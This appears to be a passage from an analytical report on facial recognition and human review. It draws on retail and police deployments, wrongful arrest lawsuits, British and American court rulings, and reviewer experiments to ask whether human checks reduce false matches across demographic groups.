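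The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or intelligence lead. If the software returned possible matches as often there as in the UK-wide figures, reviewers must have rejected nearly all of them. But the two sets of figures come from different periods, and the Scottish figure combines searches that returned no faces with searches in which an operator rejected every face.

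New York's police report that their facial identification unit received 9,850 requests in 2019 and found possible matches for 2,510, or about 25%. Investigators in the unit look through the software's candidates and pass on a possible match only if they consider it credible. This is much stricter than treating every returned face as a lead, but the count doesn't show how many of the 2,510 were the right person. The 25% also isn't comparable with the 74% in the UK inspection figures, where the software has returned a face but no person has yet checked it.

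### Rite Aid and the New Zealand supermarkets

Shop staff have less training than police, and shops have no investigation that could correct a wrong match. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described what can go wrong in its complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid (2023), which used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. When the system matched a customer to someone the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, it sent an alert to the phones of employees, who could follow the customer, ask them to leave or call the police.

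The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it raised more than 900 alerts for a single person on the list, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have been in all those places, yet in several cases employees acted on the alerts, for instance by telling customers to leave. Each employee saw only the alert in their own store, so they could not see that the matches were impossible. A simple automatic check for impossible journeys would have caught the problem.

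The complaint compares groups by neighbourhood. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where White people were. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. People in those other areas were therefore more exposed to the system, regardless of any difference in its accuracy.

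The FTC could not calculate how many false matches employees accepted in each group. One of its complaints was that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches or what staff did about them. The company disagreed with the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years.

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, ran a more careful trial in 25 stores in 2024. Two trained employees had to confirm each match before anyone approached a customer. In an inquiry report (2025), New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner counted about 226 million scans, many of which captured the same customers on repeated visits. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the system's 1,742 alerts and did not confirm the other 534 (31%).

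This rejection rate is much higher than routine approval would produce, so staff evidently did some checking. They still wrongly accused a Māori woman in Rotorua of being a banned shoplifter, which the company blamed on human error. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the similarity score required for an alert from 90% to 92.5%. The Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with privacy law but remained concerned about accuracy for Māori and Pacific people, because the software came from overseas and its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. The totals for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts are not split by ethnicity, so they can't settle that concern.

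The comparison between the two companies supports Foodstuffs' whole package of precautions, but it doesn't show how much the two-person rule contributed. Foodstuffs also had newer software, better pictures and stricter rules about whom to put on the list, and the Commissioner was monitoring the company. Any of these could have reduced the number of false matches before staff saw them.

### Approaching the wrong person after a correct alert

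In the formula W = F × A, every wrongful action begins with a false match, but shop staff can also make a mistake after a true one. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how three employees at a Sainsbury's in London told a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave after the system had raised an alert about someone else. One of them had looked back and forth between her phone and his face before nodding to her colleagues, although the system had not matched him.

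To include such cases, the formula needs another term:

wrongful actions = (false alerts × A) + (true alerts × m)

Here m is the share of true alerts after which staff approach the wrong person. Even a tiny m can matter, because a good system produces far more true alerts than false ones. With the Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true and 10 false alerts, an m of 1% would lead to about 21 wrongful stops, twice the 10 that would result if officers accepted every false alert. The force reports nothing to suggest this happens in London, but a shop assistant who gets an alert on a phone and then walks through a busy store has more opportunity to pick the wrong person.

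Reviewers would probably make this mistake more often with people whose faces they find hard to tell apart. If so, the own-race effect would add to a group's wrongful stops even if the software made no false matches. The operator's statistics would not count these stops as false matches. Sainsbury's said that the incident was not an issue with the technology, which was right in the narrow sense that the match was true.

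A second case from SmarterArticles shows an error that comparing faces cannot correct. Staff at a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that he had bought and paid for a packet of cat treats. Whoever added him to the watchlist had made the mistake, so a reviewer who confirmed that both pictures showed him would have been correct. To catch this kind of error, someone has to check the evidence before adding a person to the list. If staff suspect customers from one group more readily, later matches will reflect that unfairness, however accurate the software and its reviewers are.

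### Why the records cannot measure the effect of review

An operator that records only the people its staff act on can't calculate the wrongful acceptance rate. Suppose police wrongly stop ten people from each of two groups. The outcome is equal, but it could have come about in very different ways:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches from the system | 20 | 100 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 10 | 90 |
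| Wrongful stops | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongful acceptance rate | 50% | 10% |

In this example, review removed a fivefold imbalance. If the system had produced ten false matches for each group and reviewers had accepted them all, review would have achieved nothing, but the log of stops would be identical. Fussey and Murray's study is valuable because it includes the 16 alerts that officers rejected as well as the 22 people they stopped.

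Even a log of every alert may not show whether each one was correct. The next table sorts the alerts by what the organisations or observers established.

| Record | Alerts | Counted as true | Known to be false | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 2,077 | 2,067 | 10 | 0 |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 292 | Unspecified | 9 | 283 |
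| New Zealand supermarkets, 2024 | 1,742 | 1,208 | Unspecified | 534 |

These categories mean different things in different rows. In the London trials, "true" meant that an identity check had confirmed the match. In the New Zealand supermarkets, it meant that two employees had accepted the match, so a false match would count as true if both missed the error and the customer didn't protest. The 534 unconfirmed alerts may also include listed people whom staff failed to recognise. A shop can't demand identity documents from everyone, and police can check identity only for the people they stop.

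Privacy rules make it harder to find out who was in the crowd. The Western Australian police pixelated the faces of people who weren't on the list and deleted the images immediately, and the New Zealand supermarkets deleted nearly all theirs within a minute. This protects innocent people but removes the information needed to calculate a false alert rate for each group. An operator could have someone count a sample of passers-by at each site by apparent ethnicity, without keeping any pictures. The count would be rough because it relies on appearance, but it could still show whether Black people made up 14% or 40% of a crowd.

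None of these organisations ran its system without review for comparison, and with a watch list it would be wrong to stop people on an alert alone just to measure the effect of review. A complete log can still provide part of the answer. If the operator knows which alerts were false, it can compare the people staff stopped with those they would have stopped by acting on every alert. This comparison shows the effect of review only at the threshold in use, and the operator might have chosen a stricter threshold if it had no reviewers.

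When the threshold for the UK's database searches was temporarily raised, police had a chance to compare human review with a higher threshold. For the same kinds of search, they could have counted the false matches that operators accepted at the old threshold and the true matches lost at the new one, and broken down both counts by ethnicity and sex. The figures that emerged from the dispute show only how many fewer potential matches the searches returned.

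## Wrongful arrests and court rulings after human review failed

Operators' statistics seldom show what a reviewer did with a particular false match. Lawsuits over wrongful arrests give much more detail about what officers saw, what their rules required and which steps they skipped. Most of this detail comes from the plaintiffs, so much of it is allegation that no court has yet tested.

### Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida

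In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away and says he had never visited the town. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, supports his lawsuit. The table describes the people who could have stopped the error, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

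| Person | Information available | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant who ran the search | Phone photos of a screen showing security video, with the man's face turned and partly in shadow | Reported a "93% match" without mentioning other candidates or the poor picture |
| Investigating officer | Dillon's denial by phone, his distant home, and a scar from his hairline to his nose | Told Dillon he was convinced it was him, and kept no record of the call |
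| Restaurant manager | Six photos, shown two months after the incident | Picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure |
| Crime analyst | No sighting of Dillon's two vehicles by the county's number plate readers over three days | Ran the search, whose result the officer left out of the warrant application |
| Supervisors | The match, the line-up and the warrant application | Reviewed none of them |
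| Judge | The 93% figure and the manager's choice | Signed the arrest warrant |

The manager had also told the officer that the man was a regular customer, which is unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away. According to the complaint, the officer did not look for older video of the man's visits, request records of the mobile order he had apparently placed, or show the girl any photos. The number plate search was weak evidence, because a car may not pass any plate readers and a suspect can travel in someone else's car. But it was one of the few checks that did not depend on appearance.

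The police department's policy called matches "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination", but did not explain how to make that determination. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably have thought a photo line-up was enough.

Afterwards, the agencies involved placed responsibility on one another. The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged to the state attorney's office. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had reported the 93% match, said he would probably throw out anyone who offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Having several reviewers protects people much less if each assumes that another will do the real checking.

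The same sheriff's office has been involved in other wrongful arrests. It had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft and held him for nearly three months, until prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that a 38-year-old she calls Nick lost $45,000 and had to live apart from his daughter under a court order.

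### Arrests on a match alone

Dillon's investigator at least held a line-up. In Florence, Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that his complaint accuses the detective, Ryan Kilmer, of relying solely on the match, although department policy allowed matches only as leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. If the complaint is right, Kilmer should have checked where Osorio was at the time before the arrest, rather than leaving Osorio to prove it afterwards.

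In a similar case in Reno, Nevada, a police officer testified that arresting a man named Killinger on a facial recognition match required corroboration and that there was none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

Police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, who suspected her of bank fraud. She had never been to North Dakota. The Federation of American Scientists reports that she spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. Fargo now faces a lawsuit over the arrest. In at least four of the cases the ACLU lists, including hers, police arrested someone who lived outside the state where the crime occurred. A large database contains many people who were nowhere near the scene, so asking where the candidate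 was that day is an easy check that can expose a false match.

In some cases, comparing the faces more carefully would not have helped. Detroit police held Robert Williams for about 30 hours in January 2020 after a false match and a photo line-up. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the surveillance picture and says that a person would struggle to tell whether it showed him. The only sound answer was "can't tell", and police should then have looked for other evidence. They already had such evidence in Porcha Woodruff's case, also in Detroit. Police arrested her for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant.

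### Why a witness can repeat the software's mistake

Police often treat a witness's choice from a photo line-up as independent confirmation of a facial recognition match. But if the culprit is not in the database, the software's top candidate is an innocent look-alike. Officers then put his photo in a line-up with "fillers", people known to be innocent who are chosen because they resemble him. Since the software chose him for resembling the culprit, he will usually look more like the culprit than any filler does, and a witness who remembers the culprit well may be especially likely to pick him.

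Larger databases make this worse. A database shared by Florida police held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At one false match per million comparisons, a single search would produce about 38 false matches. Witnesses in Argueta and colleagues' experiment were also more confident about look-alikes from larger collections, so the McDonald's manager's statement that she was 100% sure gives little reassurance that she was right.

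A made-up example shows how much weaker the witness's choice becomes. Suppose one in ten candidates whom police put in a line-up is the culprit, and witnesses pick a culprit 60% of the time. If they picked an innocent candidate only 10% of the time, as they might if he had no special resemblance to the culprit, a pick would raise the chance of guilt from 10% to 40%:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

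If the innocent candidates are look-alikes whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, the same choice raises it only to 14%:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 14%

An officer who treats the look-alike as an ordinary suspect will greatly overestimate how much evidence the witness's choice adds. The choice can still add some, because a witness who saw the culprit up close may notice a difference that a blurred picture hides. The ACLU therefore overstates the point slightly when it says that the choice merely repeats the match. A witness who looks at all six photos and picks nobody also gives police a good reason to doubt the match.

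An officer who compares the candidate with the surveillance picture adds even less evidence, since the officer has no memory of the culprit and uses the same picture as the software. The ACLU says officers confirmed matches this way before the arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, who spent ten days in jail, and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland. Independent evidence has to come from something other than resemblance, such as phone location, payment records or fingerprints. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

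### What British courts have decided

In 2020, the Court of Appeal examined whether a human check satisfies British public bodies' legal duty to consider how their work might discriminate. Ed Bridges had challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force had not established whether its software made more errors for women or ethnic minorities. A lower court had given weight to the fact that officers reviewed matches before acting on them.

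The appeal judges in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* held that human review was not enough to meet the public sector equality duty. They accepted that it was an important safeguard for the person matched, but the duty required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and checking matches one at a time doesn't do that. They also noted that people make mistakes, especially in identification. The court found that the force had failed to make proper enquiries, but did not find that the software was biased.

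Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later challenged London's Metropolitan Police on different grounds, arguing that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom over when, where and against whom to use live facial recognition cameras. The law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* explains that the cameras had mistaken Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on a watch list. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints.

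High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) ruled for the police on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. Local Government Lawyer reports that they found the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy compatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. According to the news report *Court challenge over Met Police's use of live facial recognition lost*, they said the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted".

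The ruling therefore doesn't overturn the point about human review in Bridges or establish that the officers' checks work. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

### What American courts have decided

American courts have mostly asked whether a match can justify an arrest or search. In Osorio's case, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled on 6 November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. ID Tech reports that the judge saw "good reason" to think the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

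This early ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide whether Kilmer broke the law, and a decision by one federal trial judge doesn't bind other courts. It also leaves open what counts as corroboration. In Dillon's case, the police could answer that they had a witness, even though the search had probably influenced the witness's choice. The rule in Detroit and Indiana deals with that situation more directly.

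Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that a state judge in Cleveland, Ohio, excluded evidence that police had obtained through a match. The judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough on its own for a search warrant. The facial recognition search had returned pictures of several people, and the ACLU of Ohio says that police hid their use of the technology from the judge who issued the warrant. Prosecutors appealed. The judge could object to how police used the match without knowing whether it was correct. It may have been, since police say they found evidence in the suspect's home.

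New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 24 June 2026 that prosecutors must disclose any use of facial recognition in a criminal case, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The Jersey Vindicator reports that the defence may use the information to challenge witness identifications. A jury that knows software flagged the suspect first can give less weight to a witness who then chose the same face.

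### How many cases there are, and who they involve

In its July 2026 complaint, the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. The number of public cases is probably at least 17, because Kentucky, where Osorio was jailed, is not among the states listed in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, and Payne reported Nick's case only in September.

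The count of 15 isn't broken down by race. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine cases, most of them involving Black people. Lipps is white, so the harm isn't confined to one group. The two totals also depend on what each organisation includes, since 11 of the people in the ACLU's complaint had already appeared in public reports by the end of that month.

More cases from recent years will probably emerge. By the ACLU's dates, police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021 and Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but Gatlin's case became public only in January 2025 and Williams's in April 2026. For a case to become public, a wrongly arrested person has to learn that police used facial recognition, establish their innocence and find an interested lawyer or journalist. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale in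 2015. He maintained that the facial recognition match was false but could not get enough information to contest it properly.

### Why case reports cannot give a failure rate

The number of known cases in any group depends on four things:

known cases = searches × F × A × P

F is the share of searches that produce a false match, A is the share of false matches that get past every human check and lead to an arrest, and P is the chance that such an arrest becomes public. Nobody knows P. If P is one in ten, 15 known cases mean about 150 wrongful arrests in total, and if it is one in a hundred, about 1,500.

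The formula also shows why a mostly Black list of victims can't establish that reviewers are less careful with Black suspects. One group could have four times as many known cases as another because police searched for its members twice as often, using software that produced twice as many false matches per search, even if A and P were the same for both groups. The same gap could arise if the searches and software were equal but reviewers were four times as likely to let a false match through for that group. Publicity could also distort the comparison in either direction, because journalists may look for cases that fit a known pattern of bias, while the cases of people who can't afford a lawyer may never become public.

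Human review failed in every case on the list, because otherwise there would have been no arrest. When an operator rejects a false candidate, the innocent person usually never finds out, and nobody sues. Similarly, a witness picked the look-alike from a line-up in more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, but these cases do not show how often witnesses prevent an arrest by refusing to pick a look-alike.

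Arrest totals also don't show how often matches were wrong, because they include both correct and incorrect matches. New York police, for example, made 2,878 arrests following facial recognition searches in the first five years of use. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, says a Washington Post investigation showed that officers "routinely ignore protocol" and arrest the likeliest match without investigating. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants to ban police use of the technology. Even if officers skip the checks as often as he says, many of the people they arrest could still have been correctly identified.

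## Attempts to simulate building access and watch lists

Controlled experiments can measure how often reviewers accept false matches in each group, which lawsuits and operators' records do not show. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argued for such experiments in a 2020 position paper for a workshop on fair and responsible AI.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argued that companies were recommending a human in the loop with little evidence that it made results fairer, and that the own-race effect could make results less fair. Researchers had already used controlled experiments to study how people make decisions in courts and hospitals, and the team wanted similar experiments for facial recognition.

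Ideally, researchers would follow a real system over a long period, for instance by comparing months with and without a guard at an office entrance. But this would be slow and expensive, and the system's mistakes would harm real people during the study. The paper therefore recommends simulations as a cheaper and safer first step. It also warns, based on its authors' own attempt, that simulations are "surprisingly difficult" to run conclusively.

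### The unpublished experiment with 300 crowdworkers

Georgia Tech's *Facial Recognition Software Needs Human Subject Experiments* (2020) describes one such attempt. Samira Samadi, then a doctoral student at the university, and her colleagues at Microsoft Research wanted to test security guards or receptionists, but this wasn't feasible, so they recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Samadi studied how to compare faces so she could teach the skill, and tried the experiment on friends to check that it was clear.

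The participants learned how to tell faces apart and how to evaluate the software. They then saw two pictures and the software's score. Samadi expected them to show bias between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, but the results were "much different". The team couldn't tell whether participants had misunderstood the task or behaved in a biased way, and decided not to publish. Samadi said imitating a real scenario had made the task more complicated for the participants.

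Without published figures, nobody outside the team can say whether participants treated the two groups alike or differed in some unexpected way. Even a clear finding of no difference would have meant little if many participants were confused. Suppose people who understand the task wrongly accept 20% of false matches for lighter-skinned people and 30% for darker-skinned people. If half of the participants don't understand it and answer at random, the experiment will find:

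lighter-skinned people: ½ × 20% + ½ × 50% = 35%

darker-skinned people: ½ × 30% + ½ × 50% = 40%

Confusion has halved the gap, reduced the ratio from 1.5 to 1.14, and made the difference much harder to detect. If each judgement came from a different person, researchers would need about 290 judgements per group for an 80% chance of finding the original gap at the usual significance level. They would need almost 1,500 per group for the same chance of finding the smaller gap.

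Confused participants may also agree with the software every time, which would make them accept every false match in both groups and appear unbiased. To rule out confusion, researchers need separate evidence that participants understood the task, such as correct answers on pairs that nobody should get wrong. Alternatively, participants might have been biased, but the pictures of darker-skinned people might have been easier to compare, so that the two effects cancelled out.

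### Four differences between an experiment and a real door

No simulation will match a real workplace exactly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend identifying the differences so that later experiments can address them. They discuss four differences, using building access as their example.

A company usually photographs its employees in good light, facing the camera, while the camera at the door catches them in worse light and from a worse angle. Few available image collections contain such pairs, and few are demographically diverse. Researchers have often used pictures of celebrities or members of parliament, whom participants may recognise. Lighting and camera angle are also very hard to keep equal across groups. If one group's door pictures are darker, reviewers may make more mistakes with that group because of the lighting rather than demographics.

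Most participants are students or crowdworkers, who differ from guards in age, education, expertise and incentives. A guard has probably had some basic training in the system. A crowdworker paid a fixed amount per task gains by finishing quickly, while a guard has to stay until the shift ends. A guard may also know many of the employees by sight, and people are much better at recognising familiar faces. Lack of job experience may matter less, since White and colleagues found that passport officers were no more accurate than untrained people.

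A guard who lets in a stranger may lose the job or be in danger. A participant playing a guard at home faces neither risk and has no queue of employees waiting to start work. Hua and colleagues limited how long participants could see the faces to reproduce one part of this pressure, but they did not try to reproduce the rest of the job.

**Interface.** Few companies show their screens publicly, and there are no agreed guidelines for designing them, so researchers have to design their own. They must decide, for example, whether the guard sees a similarity score. This could affect fairness, because if strangers from one group tend to score closer to the threshold, a guard who sees the scores may be more willing to let them in. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that in their research, even minor changes to the screen altered participants' behaviour. A finding about reviewers may therefore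 apply only to the screen they used.

### When a less realistic task is better

Making an experiment more realistic can also limit what researchers learn from it. Suppose a developer sells the same product for office doors and stadium watch lists, and wants to know whether showing similarity scores helps reviewers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that a generic task that doesn't closely imitate either setting is more likely to capture the overall effect of the scores. A detailed simulation of an office door might produce an effect that depends on something specific to office doors.

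The unpublished experiment gives another reason to keep the task simple. A guard learns the procedure in the first few days and then repeats it for months, while a crowdworker has to learn and apply it in one sitting. Copying the procedure faithfully can therefore make the participant's experience less like the guard's.

A generic face-matching task is a poor way to estimate how many people reviewers would wrongly stop. Answering "same" lets a person in at a door but gets them stopped when a stadium checks faces against a watch list. Reviewers who want to avoid the more serious security mistake will therefore lean towards "different" at the door and "same" at the stadium. The table uses invented criteria to show how much this could matter for a reviewer who is equally good at telling faces apart in both settings, with a d′ of 2.

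| Task | Criterion (c) | Answers "same" to pairs of different people | Answers "same" to pairs of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office door | 0.4 | 8% | 73% |
| Generic task | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| Stadium watch list | −0.4 | 27% | 92% |

The generic task measures the reviewer's ability correctly but gives the wrong error rates for both settings. It would underestimate wrongful acceptances at the stadium by two-fifths. Generic experiments are therefore most useful for comparing designs. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports three experiments on how the set-up of a face matching task and the presentation of the system's predictions affect people's decisions. To estimate how many innocent people in each group its staff would stop, an operator needs a task in which each answer has consequences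 that match its own setting.

### An experiment at a simulated company entrance

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany designed an experiment much closer to the building access example. Its aim, according to an undated project description, is to find out when people and software together are most accurate at recognising faces from diverse groups. Participants play an operator at a company entrance. They see a picture of the person coming in, the most similar picture in the employee database and information from the facial recognition system. They then let the person in or ask for an ID card.

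The experiment has a two-by-two design, in which the researchers vary two factors, each with two versions, and randomly assign every participant to one of the four combinations. The description doesn't name the factors. If they were, for instance, whether operators see a similarity score and whether they must answer before seeing the system's result, the design could measure the effect of each and whether one changes the effect of the other. To learn about fairness, the researchers would also have to compare those effects across groups of faces.

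Asking for an ID card is a more realistic choice than answering "different", and it changes what a sensible operator should do. Suppose the card always settles the matter, and letting in a stranger is 50 times as bad as needlessly asking an employee for a card. The operator should then ask whenever the chance that the person is a stranger is above:

1 / (1 + 50) = about 2%

An operator who is 95% sure that the two pictures match should still ask to see the employee's card. In an ordinary face matching test, the same operator would answer "same", so error rates from such tests can't predict how often employees would have to show their cards.

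This design also lets researchers measure unfairness at a door simply by counting how often operators ask genuine employees from each group for a card. Each request is a minor nuisance, but employees in a group asked twice as often may well notice that they have to stop while colleagues walk past.

The institute does not appear to have published any results. Samadi joined it in September 2020 to lead a group that studies fairness and joint decisions by people and machines, according to Cyber Valley's *Menschen wollen der Maschine vertrauen können*. The project description lists no researchers, so it is unclear whether this experiment grew out of the one with crowdworkers.

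### Airport officers with a simulated checkpoint

The closest published work concerns airport security, where an officer compares a traveller with an identity document. *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task* (Salehi, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) studied how people's performance and trust change with the share of cases that a system passes on to them. The setup is similar to that of a door guard who deals only with people the system can't match.

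Two years later, much of the same team recruited 152 US transportation security officers at three airports for *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023). The officers watched a training video and had to answer quiz questions about it correctly, which reduced the risk of the confusion that Samadi's team encountered. To make the task feel serious, the researchers told them that the previous officer in the post had failed and been demoted.

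Each officer judged 80 pairs of photos, each with an ID photo and a supposedly live photo with an airport in the background. Half of the pairs were difficult, and most of those came from a collection of sibling photos. Real systems can also confuse siblings, as in Shaun Thompson's case. The officers gave their own answer, saw the system's answer and could then change theirs. Half of the officers used a basic screen, and the others used one that also showed the system's confidence and let them look up details such as its performance.

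Officers with the fuller screen reported more trust in the system on one of two questionnaires and took about 13 seconds per decision, compared with 11 for the others. Their accuracy was 77%, against 75% with the basic screen. This difference could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a very slight loss to a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The system was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones, so an officer who always copied it would have scored about 78%. On average, trained officers did no better than that with either screen.

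The researchers excluded six officers for very slow responses and low accuracy. This is reasonable if the officers hadn't understood the task. But if they were bad at comparing faces, excluding them makes human review look better than it would be at a real checkpoint, where those officers would still be on duty.

The experiment resembled real use in its participants and partly in its context, but it didn't test fairness. Salehi and colleagues did not record the officers' race, ethnicity or gender, because some of their partners were concerned about collecting such sensitive information from a small group of specialists. An own-race effect therefore can't be calculated from their data. Their main results also combine wrongly accepted strangers and wrongly rejected travellers into one accuracy figure for each screen.

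### Live travellers and virtual airports

Some psychologists have made the setting more realistic but left out the facial recognition system. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, 54 volunteers at London's Science Museum stood at a mock passport desk and compared a photo with a live traveller, a man wearing a lifelike mask. A live traveller adds the social side of the job, such as the awkwardness of telling someone the photo doesn't look like them. But this design produces few decisions. With one traveller, researchers can't separate the effect of his race or sex from everything else about his face, and hiring dozens of actors from each group would be expensive.

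Virtual reality is a possible compromise. Tummon, Allen and Bindemann (2019), in *Facial Identification at a Virtual Reality Airport*, call pairs of photographs a "limited proxy" for passport control because they leave out queues, time pressure and body language. In a follow-up, *Body Language Influences on Facial Identification at Passport Control* (2020), participants wore a headset and stood in a virtual booth. Computer-generated travellers queued and walked up one at a time. Participants could hold each passport photo next to the traveller's face.

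The more realistic settings used less realistic faces. Tummon and colleagues pasted photographs of German athletes' faces onto ready-made figures but could not reproduce the shape of each head. They showed 30 participants the same pairs of identities both as photographs and as portraits of the figures. Participants wrongly accepted 13% of pairs of different people as the same person in the photographs and 44% in the portraits. They recognised 83% of true matches in the photographs and 66% in the portraits.

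Comparing racial groups with such figures would be especially risky, because the researchers adjusted each face's skin colour to blend it into the figure. If this blurred one group's features more than another's, reviewers would make more mistakes with that group for a reason that doesn't exist at a real airport. All 90 participants in the first three experiments were Caucasian, so those experiments couldn't have measured an own-race effect.

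### No published simulation of a watch list

Nobody appears to have published a simulation in which reviewers check alerts from a watch list system. In some experiments, people search real railway station footage for someone they have seen in a photograph, but a watch list system does that search for its staff. These experiments don't test whether staff would reject the system's mistaken alerts.

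Airport simulations are a poor substitute for simulations of a watch list at a stadium. Answering "same" has different consequences in the two settings, and a traveller at an airport desk stands still, hands over a document and expects questions. At a stadium, someone who has done nothing to invite a check may be walking away while the reviewer looks at the screen. If the reviewer accepts the match, staff still have to find the right person in the crowd, and the Sainsbury's case shows that they can fail even when the system was correct. Experiments that use pairs of photographs leave this step out. A virtual stadium entrance could include it, if people could tell the virtual faces apart about as well as real ones.

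## How to design an experiment that answers the question

An experiment on whether human review makes facial recognition fairer has to separate two questions. The first is whether reviewers are less accurate with one group's faces when the pairs they judge are equally hard. The second is whether the software and the reviewer together leave that group worse off, given the mistakes the software actually makes.

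Review can widen the gap between groups even when reviewers are equally good with both groups' faces. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 20% of equally hard pairs in both groups, but the software finds closer look-alikes for group 2, and reviewers accept 30% of those. If the software also produces five times as many false matches for group 2 as for group 1, review raises the ratio of wrongful stops from 5 to 7.5. Hiring different reviewers would not fix this, but changing the software or the threshold might.

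### Two sets of photographs

Answering the reviewer question requires pairs that are equally hard in both groups. Jeckeln and colleagues had to build such a set from a collection with 2,411 White people and 117 Black people. The White people form about 2.9 million possible pairs and the Black people fewer than 7,000, so the closest look-alikes among the White people will usually be much more alike than those among the Black people. The researchers chose the pairs of Black people first, then looked for pairs of White people that matched them in age, gender and the setting of the photograph. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, so they also tested the pairs on people.

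If researchers keep only pairs that a pilot panel judges equally well, they remove any overall difference in difficulty between the face groups. The own-race effect can still show up, because it depends on who is judging. The test by Jeckeln and O'Toole has 25 African American and 25 Caucasian items of similar average difficulty, and each group of participants still did slightly better on faces of its own race. The pilot panel should contain equal numbers from both groups. New people should take the final test, since some pairs will seem hard only because the panel guessed badly.

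Researchers could instead match pairs by the software's similarity score, which allows for an overall difference between groups. But if the software was trained on few faces from one group, the same score may mean a closer resemblance in that group than in the other.

Making the pairs equally hard would remove part of what an experiment on the outcome question is meant to measure. Researchers should run the actual product at its planned threshold, on a list with the planned mix of people, and draw at random from the false matches. Edakoth and colleagues took the highest-scoring pairs in each false match interval to learn roughly how badly reviewers could do, whereas a random draw estimates how reviewers would do on average. Jeckeln and colleagues' final set is unsuitable for this purpose because two leading commercial systems judged every pair in it correctly.

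Finding enough real false matches requires a large collection of photographs. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, researchers need 10 million pairs to find 100 false matches, and they can form that many pairs from photographs of about 4,500 people in the group. At one in a million, they need about 14,000 people, and at one in 10 million, almost 45,000. The group with the lowest false match rate therefore determines how large the collection must be.

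### Who sees what

The experiment compares four ways of reaching a decision.

| Condition | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | Staff act on every match | The inequality before review |
| Reviewer alone | The reviewer sees two pictures and no answer from the system | The reviewer's own ability and leaning |
| Answer shown | The reviewer sees the pictures and the system's answer together | Review as most organisations practise it |
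| Answer after commitment | The reviewer records a decision, sees the system's answer and may then change the decision | Whether deciding first protects against the system's mistakes |

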